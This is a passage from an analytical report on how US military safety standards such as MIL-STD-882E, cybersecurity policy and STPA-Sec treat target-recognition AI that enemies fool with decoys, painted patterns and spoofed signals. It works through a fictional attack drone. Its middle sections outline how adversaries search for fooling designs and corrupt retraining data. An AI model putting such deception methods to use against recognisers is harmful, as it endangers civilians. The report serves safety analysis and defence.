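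None of this requires a machine-learning recogniser. The radar receives a genuine strong echo, and a human looking at the same track may be unable to tell the decoy from a weapon. Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes electronic decoys, thinks deception should also be aimed at automated classifiers. Although he has a commercial interest in decoys, he describes the classifiers' susceptibility as "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a classifier trained on confirmed examples of a decoy to recognise that decoy in future.

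Decoys meant to fool machine vision are now appearing. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in trenches that an AI system could mistake for real troops and waste ammunition on. There is no report of a drone attacking one. Other decoys are clearly meant to fool people. *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express, December 2026) describes fake launchers that Russian troops leave in plain view near far better hidden real weapons.

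Testing a recogniser on held-out examples of real soldiers, launchers and empty trenches would not show how it responds to dummies. Testers should add dummies to the set, but they would learn only how it responds to the types they had thought of or captured.

### Two strikes that were not recognition errors

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12. Members of Congress asked whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target. The evidence so far suggests the error came from old information. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central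 Command had derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame.

Those accounts come mostly from anonymous or former officials, and Congress was still waiting for an official explanation when Air Force Times reported on them. If they are right, people sent the missile to the school because of an outdated entry in a target database. No sensor mistook the school for a barracks, so distribution shift, decoys and adversarial examples would not explain the strike. Testing an image recogniser would not have revealed the outdated entry, but better checks on the database might have saved the children.

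In the second strike, the weapon probably did choose its own target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that it then selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. A researcher at CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a targeting system killing civilians.

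The evidence of autonomy is fairly good. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, and the drones in the group transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian officials say they could read the onboard computer's unencrypted code, which listed the kinds of target the computer had been trained to recognise. However, the investigators work for one side in the war, and the computers that reporters photographed were in two other drones. Meduza (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

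It apparently failed to get around a building, which suggests a problem with navigation or flight control. There is no evidence that it mistook anything for a propane tank. One Ukrainian expert said its makers had trained it in virtual reality, so differences between simulated and real streets might have contributed, but nobody has shown that they did. Even a perfect score on a test of recognising propane tanks might not have predicted the crash.

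### How the three failures compare

Judging by field evidence alone, adversarial examples get more attention than they deserve. The strongest evidence is for distribution shift, and includes an official account of a recogniser failing on a new sensor and second-hand Pentagon figures on the effect of snow. Decoys have been shown to exhaust air defences, but their effect on learned recognisers is still mostly expected rather than observed. Computed adversarial patterns have been tested only in experiments. Zhang and colleagues at RAND predicted roughly this when they argued that attackers usually have cheaper options.

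The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that computed patterns do not work, though. When a recogniser misses a truck, it leaves no report to investigate. Armed forces also have reason to conceal both their successful tricks and their failures. Zebra stripes made the news because anybody could photograph them, while a computed pattern in military colours could pass for ordinary camouflage. There has also been little for such patterns to fool. According to Meduza, machine vision until recently was used at scale only to lock onto a target after an operator had chosen it.

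Simple deception also raises the problem of worst-case error, even if nobody computes an attack. The Radionavigation Laboratory notes that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and Ukrainian forces keep adapting. An army that tries one paint scheme after another and keeps those whose trucks survive is searching by trial and error for a change that the recogniser cannot handle, and it can do this without a copy of the model. Developers can make their tests more realistic by adding tyres, stripes and mannequins to the images, but they will still be testing against disguises that the enemy has already used.

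## How does US hazard analysis treat a target recogniser that is fooled?

Under MIL-STD-882E, safety engineers can record enemy deception as a cause of accidental deaths, but the standard doesn't require them to consider an enemy. They must carry out its most rigorous software analysis on a recogniser that can kill without anyone being able to intervene, though they learn little about a trained network from much of that analysis. A recogniser that misses its target or wastes a missile on a decoy may fall outside the standard.

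The current text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) as amended by Change 1, which the department issued on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) listed the amendments in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. They add a definition of civilian harm and a reference to requirements for reducing it, update some citations and tighten the contractual language. None concerns AI or autonomy. The list includes no change to the definition of a mishap or to the tables for rating risk and software, so the 2012 wording of those should still apply.

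According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, Pentagon policy directs each program's lead engineer to use the standard's method. How much of the standard binds a contractor depends on the contract. If the contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The government must order more detailed analyses task by task.

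### One recogniser from hazard to acceptance

Suppose a US program is building a small attack drone that nobody can call off after launch. It flies to a stretch of road, searches for armoured troop carriers with a camera and a trained recogniser, and attacks the first one it finds. The drone and its figures are fictional, but the example uses the standard's categories.

The program manager and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards. They also set up a hazard tracking system to log each hazard, its risk, the remedies and the decision to accept the remaining risk. Then they look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the human interface, the intended use and the operating environment. One hazard in the log would be that the recogniser can label a civilian bus a troop carrier while the drone is free to attack, and the resulting mishap would be the death of the passengers.

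The team rates this mishap for severity and probability. Anything that could kill a person is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories, regardless of the number of deaths. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable", with a separate level for hazards that no longer exist. In an appendix's example figures, "remote" means less than one in 1,000 but at least one in a million. If the engineers expect one such strike in 2,000 flights, the probability is remote and the risk is Serious, the second-highest of four levels. At one in 500 flights, the probability would be "occasional" and the risk High.

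An enemy can change this rating without touching the drone. If someone puts patterns on buses that make the recogniser report them as troop carriers, the rate might rise from one strike in 2,000 flights to one in 20. The standard describes "representative" data as preferable for such estimates, but data collected before the patterns appeared would no longer be representative.

The team rates the software separately. The recogniser belongs in software control category 1, "autonomous", which covers software that controls safety-significant hardware when no person or system can safely intervene. Category 1 and catastrophic severity give a software criticality index of 1, the most demanding on a scale from 1 to 5. The program must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing.

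A program that skips some of this work can still field the drone, but its manager has to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager must also either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk.

The standard ranks remedies by effectiveness. The best is a design that removes the hazard, such as a drone with no warhead that only reports what it finds. Design changes that lower the risk, perhaps retraining on more images of buses, come second. Added devices, such as a second sensor that must agree before an attack, come third. Warning devices rank below these, and procedures and training come last. For a hazard that could kill, programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

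Engineers then check by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that each remedy is in place and works. Before the drone can put anyone at risk, an official designated by Pentagon acquisition rules must accept the remaining risk. If that risk is Serious or High, a representative of the drone's users must also formally agree. No one represents the bus passengers in this process. After fielding, the program office keeps the log up to date and revises its risk estimate if mishap reports show that the risk is higher or lower than expected.

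### If the recogniser only advises

Now suppose the drone sends video to an operator. The recogniser draws a box around anything it takes for a troop carrier, and the operator decides whether to attack. The software is the same, and the severity remains catastrophic because a wrong label could still lead to deaths. But the control category changes, which may change the index.

| Control category | What the software does | Index if someone could die | Required work |
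|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts, with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard; or displays information that demands immediate action | 1 | Same as above |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | Same, without code analysis |
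| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 | None |

A program could put the advisory recogniser in category 4, because it only supplies information for a decision. The index would change from 1 to 3, and the program would no longer have to analyse the design or the code. Skipping the design analysis could matter a lot, because that is the natural place to examine the network and its training data. Skipping the code analysis would matter little for a trained network.

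The standard's wording makes this choice debatable. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term reserved for marginal or negligible mishaps, and a label that could lead to an attack on a bus is far more serious. Category 3 does cover safety-critical information, but only when the system has several independent safeguards, and an operator who sees the same blurred video as the recogniser is hardly an independent safeguard. A strict engineer could therefore choose category 2 and keep the index at 1, though a lenient one could defend category 4 because the standard's table has an entry for it with catastrophic severity.

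There is good reason to be strict about lowering the index when a human makes the decision, because the program then does less work on a recogniser that a tired operator may be relying on. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in the Naval Postgraduate School report *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, write that people who supervise automated systems often do it badly. They misread the interface, come to depend on the automation, tire of watching and lose skills they no longer practise. The Patriot crews of 2003 had several of these problems.

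The standard also uses "autonomous" differently from Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, while the standard classifies software by whether anything can stop it from causing harm. If an operator selects a truck and launches a missile that homes in on it and cannot be recalled, the missile may be semi-autonomous under the directive, yet its homing software could belong in the standard's category 1. A drone that selects its own targets while an operator supervises and can abort the attack is autonomous under the directive, but its software might belong in category 2.

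### Which failures count as mishaps

Whether a strike caused by spoofing counts as a mishap depends largely on the word "unintentional" in the definition. The standard does not specify whose intention counts, but because it concerns the safety of the department's own systems, the natural reading is the user's. On that reading, if a patterned bus fools the drone, the passengers' deaths are unintentional even if the enemy arranged the strike on purpose, because the people who launched the drone did not intend to kill them. The Patriot shootdowns would clearly qualify. Although the foreword refers to "accidental" death, which could be read to exclude a death engineered by an enemy, the passengers would still have died because a US weapon attacked something its users did not mean to attack.

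A missed target is different because a drone that flies past a real troop carrier has not itself harmed anyone. The soldiers inside may kill someone the next day, but the enemy would have caused those deaths intentionally. The same reasoning applies, less comfortably, to a ship whose defences fail to recognise an incoming missile. Engineers would probably treat that as a performance failure rather than an accident, even though sailors would die.

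A missile spent on a decoy is harder to classify. The unintentional loss of equipment can be a mishap, and the loss of a $2 million interceptor would reach the second-highest severity category on cost alone. But the crew meant to fire the interceptor, and interceptors are meant to be used up. If that makes the loss intentional, hazard analysis leaves out the exhaustion of air defences, which is the best-documented effect of decoys in Ukraine. A decoy would become a safety matter if an attack on it killed residents of a neighbouring block of flats.

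A safety standard can leave some weapon failures to performance testing, but safety and performance are hard to separate in a target recogniser. Raising the recogniser's score threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A safety team that counts only false alarms, such as a bus mistaken for a target, would record this as an improvement even though the drone misses more real targets.

Change 1 extends the standard's coverage of harm to civilians but does not change its definition of a mishap. It defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations in hostilities, and does not require the harm to be unintentional. The new term enters the process through a list of example requirements that a program may identify as applying to its system. The list now includes requirements for reducing civilian harm, alongside such things as noise limits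 and rules against pollution. This helps only if somebody has written a civilian-harm requirement that applies to the recogniser.

The change to the standard came from a 2022 Pentagon action plan, which suggested features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of the explosion. These would limit the damage from a wrong label but would not make one less likely. According to Hales, the change arose from the plan's objective on understanding the civilian environment, not from its objective on target misidentification.

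### Whether anyone must consider the enemy

The Department of Defense defines a causal factor as "one or several mechanisms that trigger the hazard that may result in a mishap". This definition covers both accidental causes, such as snow on the lens, and deliberate ones, such as a pattern that an enemy has glued to a bus. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), an official guide to applying the standard's software rules, supports this broad reading by including external events and environmental effects in its definition of causal factors. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a personal presentation by a Navy safety specialist, reproduces a list of causal factors for AI that includes adversarial attacks by hacking, deception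 and false data.

A conscientious team could reasonably argue that it has to consider deception, because hazard identification must cover the operating environment and a combat drone's environment contains an enemy. But the standard gives this argument little support. The specific sources it tells teams to use are mishap data, health data, the characteristics and skills of users, and lessons from earlier systems. Most of these describe past experience and none is an assessment of what an enemy could do next, so a trick that no enemy has yet used on a US weapon would not appear in them.

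Even a team that includes deception in its hazard analysis can cover it in a single line. The tracking system must contain the hazard, its risk and its remedies, but it need not contain a threat model. An entry such as "enemy markings confuse recogniser" would be acceptable without stating how large the markings are, whether the enemy has a copy of the model, or how many designs the testers tried. The engineers could test three painted buses, see no false reports and record the remedy as verified.

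The customary division of work also makes hazard analysis less likely to consider enemy action. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, describes the Army Aviation and Missile Command's traditional arrangement, in which software safety engineers handle software, cybersecurity staff handle cybersecurity controls, and survivability specialists handle threats. A bus with a pattern that fools the recogniser concerns all three groups, so each could reasonably assume that another is dealing with it.

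### Why the standard relies on rigor instead of failure rates

Batteries wear out, so engineers can estimate how often one will fail from past failures of similar batteries. Software does not wear out, and every copy makes the same mistake on the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often that input occurs. Paragraph 4.4 of the standard therefore rules out relying only on severity and probability for software, since the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". Programs use the criticality index instead.

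Paragraph 4.4 is right about target recognisers too, although its drafters had ordinary software in mind. Testers can show a recogniser thousands of labelled images and count its mistakes, but that count gives only an average error, and an enemy can push the recogniser towards its worst case.

The joint-service guide offers a more useful way to deal with deception. Engineers sometimes draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a mishap, and multiply the probabilities along each path. In the guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities recommend setting the probability of software failure to one, so that the tree shows how much safety depends on everything else.

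Suppose a bus comes into view on one flight in ten, and the program has added a thermal camera that must confirm each target. If the thermal camera wrongly confirms one bus in 100, and the recogniser's error rate is 2 per cent, the drone will attack a bus about once in 50,000 flights. If the recogniser always fails, the rate rises to once in 1,000 flights. On the standard's example scale, this increase moves the probability from remote to occasional and the risk from Serious to High.

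Assuming that the software always fails is the same as assuming that an attacker always succeeds, so this method gives a worst-case result without requiring analysts to find the attack. However, the guide recommends it only to programs that use quantitative fault trees, and the multiplication is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. A disguise with both the right pattern and the right heat would also fool the thermal camera, and the drone would then attack a bus on one flight in ten.

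### What the tasks reveal about a trained network

The standard defines software as the instructions and data that enable a computer to do its work. A network's weights are such data, so the standard covers them. But the required tasks mainly examine what people have written, which does not include the weights.

The standard gives little detail about the tasks. A presentation to NDIA, the US defence industry association, pointed out that the table contains nothing on specific tasks or the evidence they should produce. The joint-service guide supplies much of this detail. Under the guide, engineers trace each safety requirement from the hazard to the design, then to the code and then to a test.

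Tracing works well for a rule such as "the drone must not attack outside its assigned area". An engineer can find the lines of code that compare the drone's position with the boundary, check them, and test positions just inside and just outside. No such lines exist for the rule "the drone must not attack buses". The behaviour comes from a very large number of weights, none of which represents "bus" by itself, so the engineer's only evidence is the test results.

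Kroll and Berzins trace the problem to the lack of an explicit specification. Engineers verify ordinary software by comparing its behaviour with a description of what it should do in each situation. Developers of a learned model instead choose data and a training objective, which define its behaviour only indirectly. No list of images could cover everything a drone might see on a road, so testers have no complete standard of correct behaviour to compare the model with.

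Some of the required analysis is still worth doing. Analysing the requirements can force a program to decide which vehicles, weather and viewing angles the recogniser must handle, and how many false reports are tolerable. Analysing the architecture shows whether any safeguard would stop a wrong label from causing an explosion, and may be the most valuable task. Analysing the design can reveal that the training data include no snow, but only if the engineers treat those data as part of the design, which the standard does not tell them to do.

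An index of 1 adds code analysis, which helps least. A neural network's code mostly loads the weights, then multiplies and adds. Suppose two recognisers have identical code, but one was trained on good data and the other on images in which half the buses are labelled "troop carrier". A code review would give the same result for both. Reviewers could find a memory error or a calculation that takes too long, either of which can be dangerous, but they could not tell which recogniser mistakes buses for troop carriers. Testing for code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run, has the same limitation, because a single image will run nearly all of the code.

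That leaves "in-depth safety-specific testing". A demanding program office could insist that this include decoys, printed patterns and a red team, but it could also consist of a large set of ordinary images. An appendix suggests tests with out-of-bounds inputs and tests of failure modes, but it is only guidance and includes no test against an adversary. An image of a patterned bus also need not be out of bounds in the usual sense, since every pixel has a permitted value. But the same appendix advises engineers to treat insufficient evidence as a risk, so a safety engineer who sees that nobody has tested a recogniser against deception could cite it and refuse to rate the risk as low.

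The Air Force has acknowledged part of the problem. Its Life Cycle Management Center warned in a 2022 aircraft safety advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, that ordinary software testing and analysis may be insufficient for neural networks. It told program offices to consult experts early and to expect to need special architectures and tailored standards. It gave "non-deterministic" behaviour as one reason, but that poorly describes most target recognisers, since a network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. The problem is that nobody can list in advance which images it will get wrong.

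Retraining also makes the method harder to apply. Under the joint-service guide, a remedy is complete only when engineers have analysed and retested the changed software at its required level of rigor, including checks that the old functions still work. For a recogniser with an index of 1, this could take far longer than painting a truck, so a program that follows the guide closely may leave a known weakness in service for months. If soldiers retrain the model themselves, as Schuyler Moore proposed, it may learn to recognise striped trucks but become worse at telling buses from troop carriers.

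### The unfinished AI revision

The mandatory sections of the 2012 text do not mention AI or machine learning. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, hazards from AI and autonomous weapons "must be assessed" under the standard. That follows from the standard's coverage of all software, but it gives engineers no method for the assessment. In October 2023, just after Change 1 appeared, Green confirmed that the standard contained no guidance on AI.

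In January 2021 the Air Force drafted a successor to the existing standard, MIL-STD-882F, and wrote in the cover letter that the existing guidance on machine learning and AI was "woefully lacking". The draft included some AI safety tasks for contractors, but the drafters had not finished a criticality index for AI. The Pentagon then set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard or replace it with one from outside government. The group identified 31 possible replacements, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022.

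DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the current standard by October 2024. If senior officials approved a revision, the Air Force would prepare and publish 882F in increments. Mutuel lists AI and civilian harm among the subjects planned for 882F. The catalogue entry in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) gives Change 1 as the current version and shows no 882F.

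The services have also worked on their own guidance. Mutuel considers current safety requirements "likely not adapted" to AI, and reports that the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun revising its software safety regulation to adapt the criteria for severity, software control and level of rigor, as well as the assessment of defects. For the Navy, Nagy (2022) proposed fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, covering five stages from requirements to testing. Each task gives developers questions to consider, and which tasks a program performs depends on the confidence it needs. Green illustrates their use with a pair of package-delivery robots, an example in which nobody is trying to fool the recogniser.

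## Why are accident and attack analysed separately, and can they be joined?

Safety engineers have traditionally studied how a system can go wrong by itself, while security engineers study what an opponent could do to it. An enemy who paints a bus to fool a target recogniser creates a problem for both fields. Several methods combine the two analyses and can reveal causes that a search for broken parts would miss. However, they do not show how often an enemy will fool a recogniser, and there is little evidence on how well they work.

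### Chance and choice

In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. Machines then consisted largely of parts, such as relays and valves, that fail at measurable rates, and safety analysts combined those rates into the probability of an accident. Later they also had to deal with design errors, such as a software requirement that doesn't cover a dangerous situation. Design errors have no natural failure rate, but like part failures they are unintentional.

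Computer security, by contrast, began when people with different clearances were starting to share one computer, and one of them might be a spy. Analysts had to imagine what that person would try.

The two fields developed their own "regulations, standards, cultures, and practices", according to Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues in *Security-Informed Safety*. Fleming writes in *Introduction to STPA‐Sec* that cybersecurity still reflects its origins in pure information technology rather than in machines that act on the physical world. AI research is similarly divided. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* covers mainly conventional security and leaves attacks on a model's behaviour to a separate literature. The US standards agency NIST (2025) does the reverse in its classification of attacks on machine learning.

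### What a search does to a failure rate

Suppose testers show a recogniser 10,000 ordinary buses and it labels two of them troop carriers. The measured error rate is one in 5,000, which is a reasonable forecast as long as future buses look like the ones in the test.

Now suppose an enemy wants the drone to attack a bus, and that one in 5,000 random paint designs would cause the error. If the enemy tries *k* designs, the chance of finding at least one that works is

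1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^*k*

At an error rate of one in 5,000, an attacker who guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding a design that fools the system within 5,000 tries, and a 95 per cent chance within 15,000. A computer can run that many tries quickly against a substitute model, and an attacker who computes a pattern usually needs far fewer than one who guesses. The enemy can then put the successful design on every bus. The error rate on those buses could be close to 100 per cent, even though the testers' measurement of one in 5,000 was correct. Their figure is then some guide to how hard the failure is to find, but it reveals very little about how often the failure will happen.

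Real attacks are harder than this. A design that works on a substitute recogniser may fail on the real one, and RAND's printed patterns stopped working above about 100 feet. These obstacles make the search take more effort, but they do not make its outcome random.

Past attacks are also a poor guide to how often an enemy will try. The recorded frequency is zero before the first attempt, and afterwards it depends on whether the trick worked and how the other side responded. In slides for a talk, the MIT safety researcher Leveson (2019) lists the absence of feedback loops among the assumptions behind analysing a system part by part. An army that repaints its trucks according to which ones survived creates a feedback loop. Analysts could replace past frequencies with a model of the enemy's costs and aims, but they would have to guess most of the numbers in it.

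### What military cybersecurity protects

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), also called DoDI 8500.01, sets the department's basic rules for protecting its computers. The department last amended it in 2019, and CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still lists it. The instruction requires appropriate confidentiality, integrity and availability for all of the department's electronic information. US law defines integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction.

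The instruction covers platforms, including weapons, but for these the cybersecurity program "only addresses the protection of the IT included in the platform". The program should therefore protect a drone's recogniser from anyone trying to steal or alter its weights.

A painted bus does not clearly violate any of the three properties. Integrity is the most debatable. The drone's picture of the bus counts as the department's information, but nobody has modified it. The camera recorded the bus accurately, and the department's own software mislabelled it. Many decoys might come closer to violating availability if they overwhelmed the software or its operator.

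By contrast, the University of York describes an attack in which someone sends falsified data to an autonomous vehicle's planning software. The vehicle could then crash into obstacles that its laser sensors had detected. This is a plain breach of integrity, because the data are already false when they reach the planner.

The instruction also has a broader requirement for "operational resilience", which it defines as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to events that may cause harm or stop a system from performing its mission. Fooling a recogniser would be such an event. However, the ways it lists to achieve resilience concern such things as trustworthy suppliers, penetration testing, secure transmission and working without a network, and none deals with a deceptive object in front of a sensor.

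NIST's answer is clearer. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a model "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the output the attacker wants. It counts adversarial examples as integrity violations, and its classification covers radar and infrared images. A painted bus would therefore be an integrity violation even though the computer and its data are intact. An inflatable tank is less certain, because NIST describes adversarial examples as altered versions of an original input, and an inflatable tank involves no altered original. It would probably still fit the broader definition of an integrity violation. But NIST's terminology is voluntary and does not require weapons programs to test for either kind of deception.

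The Pentagon's advice on AI security covers the threat but offers little protection against it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) lists evasion of the model, "chaff data" and access to the physical environment among the threats to AI systems in use. Its main remedies are configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Most of these make it harder to copy or alter the model, which could hinder an attacker who needs a copy but would not help the drone classify a painted bus correctly.

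Monitoring might reveal strange results, and the guide also lists input validation, which a program could interpret as checking for suspicious images. But programs choose which of the guide's measures to apply. The officials who authorise a system's use "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a successor to the risk process that the guide is based on. The new process includes "threat-informed testing", which could cover painted vehicles if assessors regard them as a cyber threat.

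The National Academies also recommended adding attacks on the AI component's confidentiality, integrity and availability to ordinary cybersecurity tests.

### STPA-Sec and one unsafe command

Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. Under this definition, both differ from reliability. For example, a drone that reliably attacks painted buses is neither safe nor secure. Security, under the same definition, also covers more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

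*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presented STPA-Sec, a method based on this approach. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a form of hazard analysis that treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. A command can be unsafe even when every part works as designed. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and work down to the causes, instead of starting with a list of threats. A presentation hosted by INCOSE (2021), the international society for systems engineers, divides the work into conceptual, architectural and design analysis.

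For the fictional drone that hunts troop carriers along a road, the team first chooses the losses. These would include the deaths of civilians or friendly soldiers. The team could also add a missed target or a drone wasted on a decoy, though these may not count as mishaps under MIL-STD-882E. The hazard is that the drone is free to attack while aiming at something that is not a target. The corresponding constraint is that it must not attack in that situation.

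The team then draws the control structure. A commander gives the drone a mission file with an area and a list of target types. The camera and recogniser supply labels to the decision software, which commands the attack. Damage reports go back to the commander and to the developers, who use them to retrain the model.

A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it when it should not, fails to give it when needed, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. "Engage when the object is not a target" is an example of the first kind. The team examines the control structure to find what could cause it. A failure-based analysis would find a cracked lens, a corrupted memory chip or a short circuit, but the causes below can occur without any broken part.

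| Part of the system | How it could lead to the unsafe command |
|---|---|
| Scene | An enemy paints a bus with a pattern that the recogniser labels a troop carrier |
| Sensors | A heated decoy fools both the camera and the thermal sensor that should have caught the mistake |
| Recogniser | The model has no class for combine harvesters and gives one a high score as a troop carrier |
| Tracker | A bus passes in front of a real troop carrier, and the tracker follows the bus under the old label |
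| Navigation | False satellite signals lead the drone out of its area, where it correctly recognises a troop carrier belonging to its own side |
| Mission file | Friendly forces have captured the road since the commander prepared the file |
| Damage reports | Analysts record a burnt decoy as a destroyed troop carrier, and developers train the next model on its picture |
| Developers | After complaints about missed targets, they lower the score threshold without retesting on buses |

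In the navigation and mission-file cases, the recogniser identifies the vehicle type correctly, so testing it more thoroughly would not reveal the problem. In the damage-report case, the attack works through the defender's own retraining.

A good safety engineer could think of many of these causes without STPA-Sec, but the method requires the team to consider every command and every source of feedback. It does not estimate how often a pattern will fool the recogniser. The team might conclude that two different kinds of sensor must confirm each target, but someone would still have to test whether the same disguise fools both.

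### Safety cases that include an opponent

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Many engineers still treated safety and security separately when *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) called that position "increasingly untenable". The paper examined how security could affect an existing safety case and outlined a method for assessing the risks.

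One claim about the drone might be that it will attack a bus on no more than one flight in 2,000. The evidence is a test on thousands of images, and the argument rests on the assumption that those images represent what the drone will meet in use. In a security-informed review, reviewers would consider whether someone could tamper with the test data and whether an enemy could make the assumption false, for example by painting buses.

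The developers then have two honest options. They can either restrict the claim to places where nobody is trying to deceive the drone, which would make the claim nearly useless in a war, or add evidence from a red team with a stated threat model. The second option shows much more clearly what they have and have not tested.

The case would also need frequent revision. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, warn that cyber threats greatly change the traditional pace of safety engineering. Camouflage would have the same effect if an enemy can change its paint overnight. The UK Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) reports that there is little guidance on structuring a joint safety and security argument, and offers a framework for one.

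### Two standards for road vehicles

Carmakers divide the problem differently. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers vehicles that behave dangerously though nothing has broken, for example because a camera fails to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky. Engineers look for "triggering conditions" that expose such weaknesses. They sort driving scenarios by whether each is known and whether it is hazardous, then try to shrink the two hazardous groups through redesign and testing.

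ISO 21448 leaves cyberattacks to ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under that standard, engineers identify what needs protection, the harm an attack could cause, and the steps an attacker would take. They rate how severe the harm would be and how feasible the attack is. One permitted method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need.

ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 together cover much more than a search for broken parts, but it is unclear which one applies to a sticker that someone puts on a stop sign to fool cars. The sticker is part of the scene, like a faded sign, which suggests ISO 21448. Yet someone put it there deliberately, which suggests ISO/SAE 21434, although that standard mainly concerns the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Carmakers can tolerate some uncertainty here because few people on the road are trying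 to fool their cars, but a weapon's designers have to expect such attempts.

The alternative is to extend hazard analysis to cover malicious events as well as accidents. *A unified versus integrated approach*, from the technical publisher Packt, calls this a unified approach. It describes completely separate work as inefficient, but says the choice between unifying the methods and integrating them is "not so obvious".

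### Objections to joining them

A reasonable objection to a combined analysis is that it will produce more scenarios than anyone can examine. The single command above had eight causes, and each could have hundreds of variants. *SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) addresses this by combining a model of the attacker with categories of faults and separating an error's effect from its cause. A painted bus, a dirty lens and a corrupted file can all produce the same effect, a confident but wrong label. Engineers can design a safeguard against that label without listing every cause. This makes the design work manageable, but testers still need specific causes, and a safeguard that catches errors from dirt may not catch those from a decoy.

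Secrecy is a harder problem. Safety engineers learn from accidents by sharing hazard records across programs and with contractors. If a red team finds a paint design that defeats a recogniser, an adversary could use the hazard record to attack that recogniser. A program could put the effect and its severity in the ordinary log and keep the design in a classified annex. But engineers on other programs with similar recognisers may not learn what went wrong, and the official who accepts the risk needs access to the annex to judge the evidence.

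Remedies for accidents and attacks can also conflict. A radio link lets an operator call off a mistaken attack, but it gives the enemy a signal to jam or imitate. A drone that holds its fire when two sensors disagree is less likely to hit a bus by mistake, but an enemy could protect a real troop carrier by fooling one sensor. Joint analysis can reveal these conflicts while the design is still easy to change, though it does not remove them.

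Nobody can reliably estimate how likely an attack is. STPA-Sec largely avoids the problem by focusing on how the system could enter a vulnerable state, while ISO/SAE 21434 uses ratings of how feasible an attack is instead of past frequency. Both are better than inventing a probability, although feasibility ratings still depend on judgement. A program can also make a conditional claim, such as "if the enemy can paint the roof but has no copy of the model, the error rate is below 5 per cent". Testers can try to disprove it without knowing how often the enemy will attack.

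STPA-Sec moves attention away from threats, which is a weakness because a conditional claim requires a threat model. The method can show where deception would matter, but testers need a threat model to measure how well the recogniser resists deception.

Evidence that the combined methods work comes mostly from demonstrations by people who developed or favour them. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues applied theirs to a smart device, an instrument with built-in software. An early version of the *STPA Primer* has a chapter on evaluating the original STPA on real systems, but its chapter on security is incomplete. Such demonstrations can show that a method is usable and produces sensible requirements, but not that it finds more of the dangerous causes than experienced safety and security engineers would find by talking to each other. No public trial appears to have made that comparison on a military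 target recogniser.

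## What does autonomy review ask about enemy interference?

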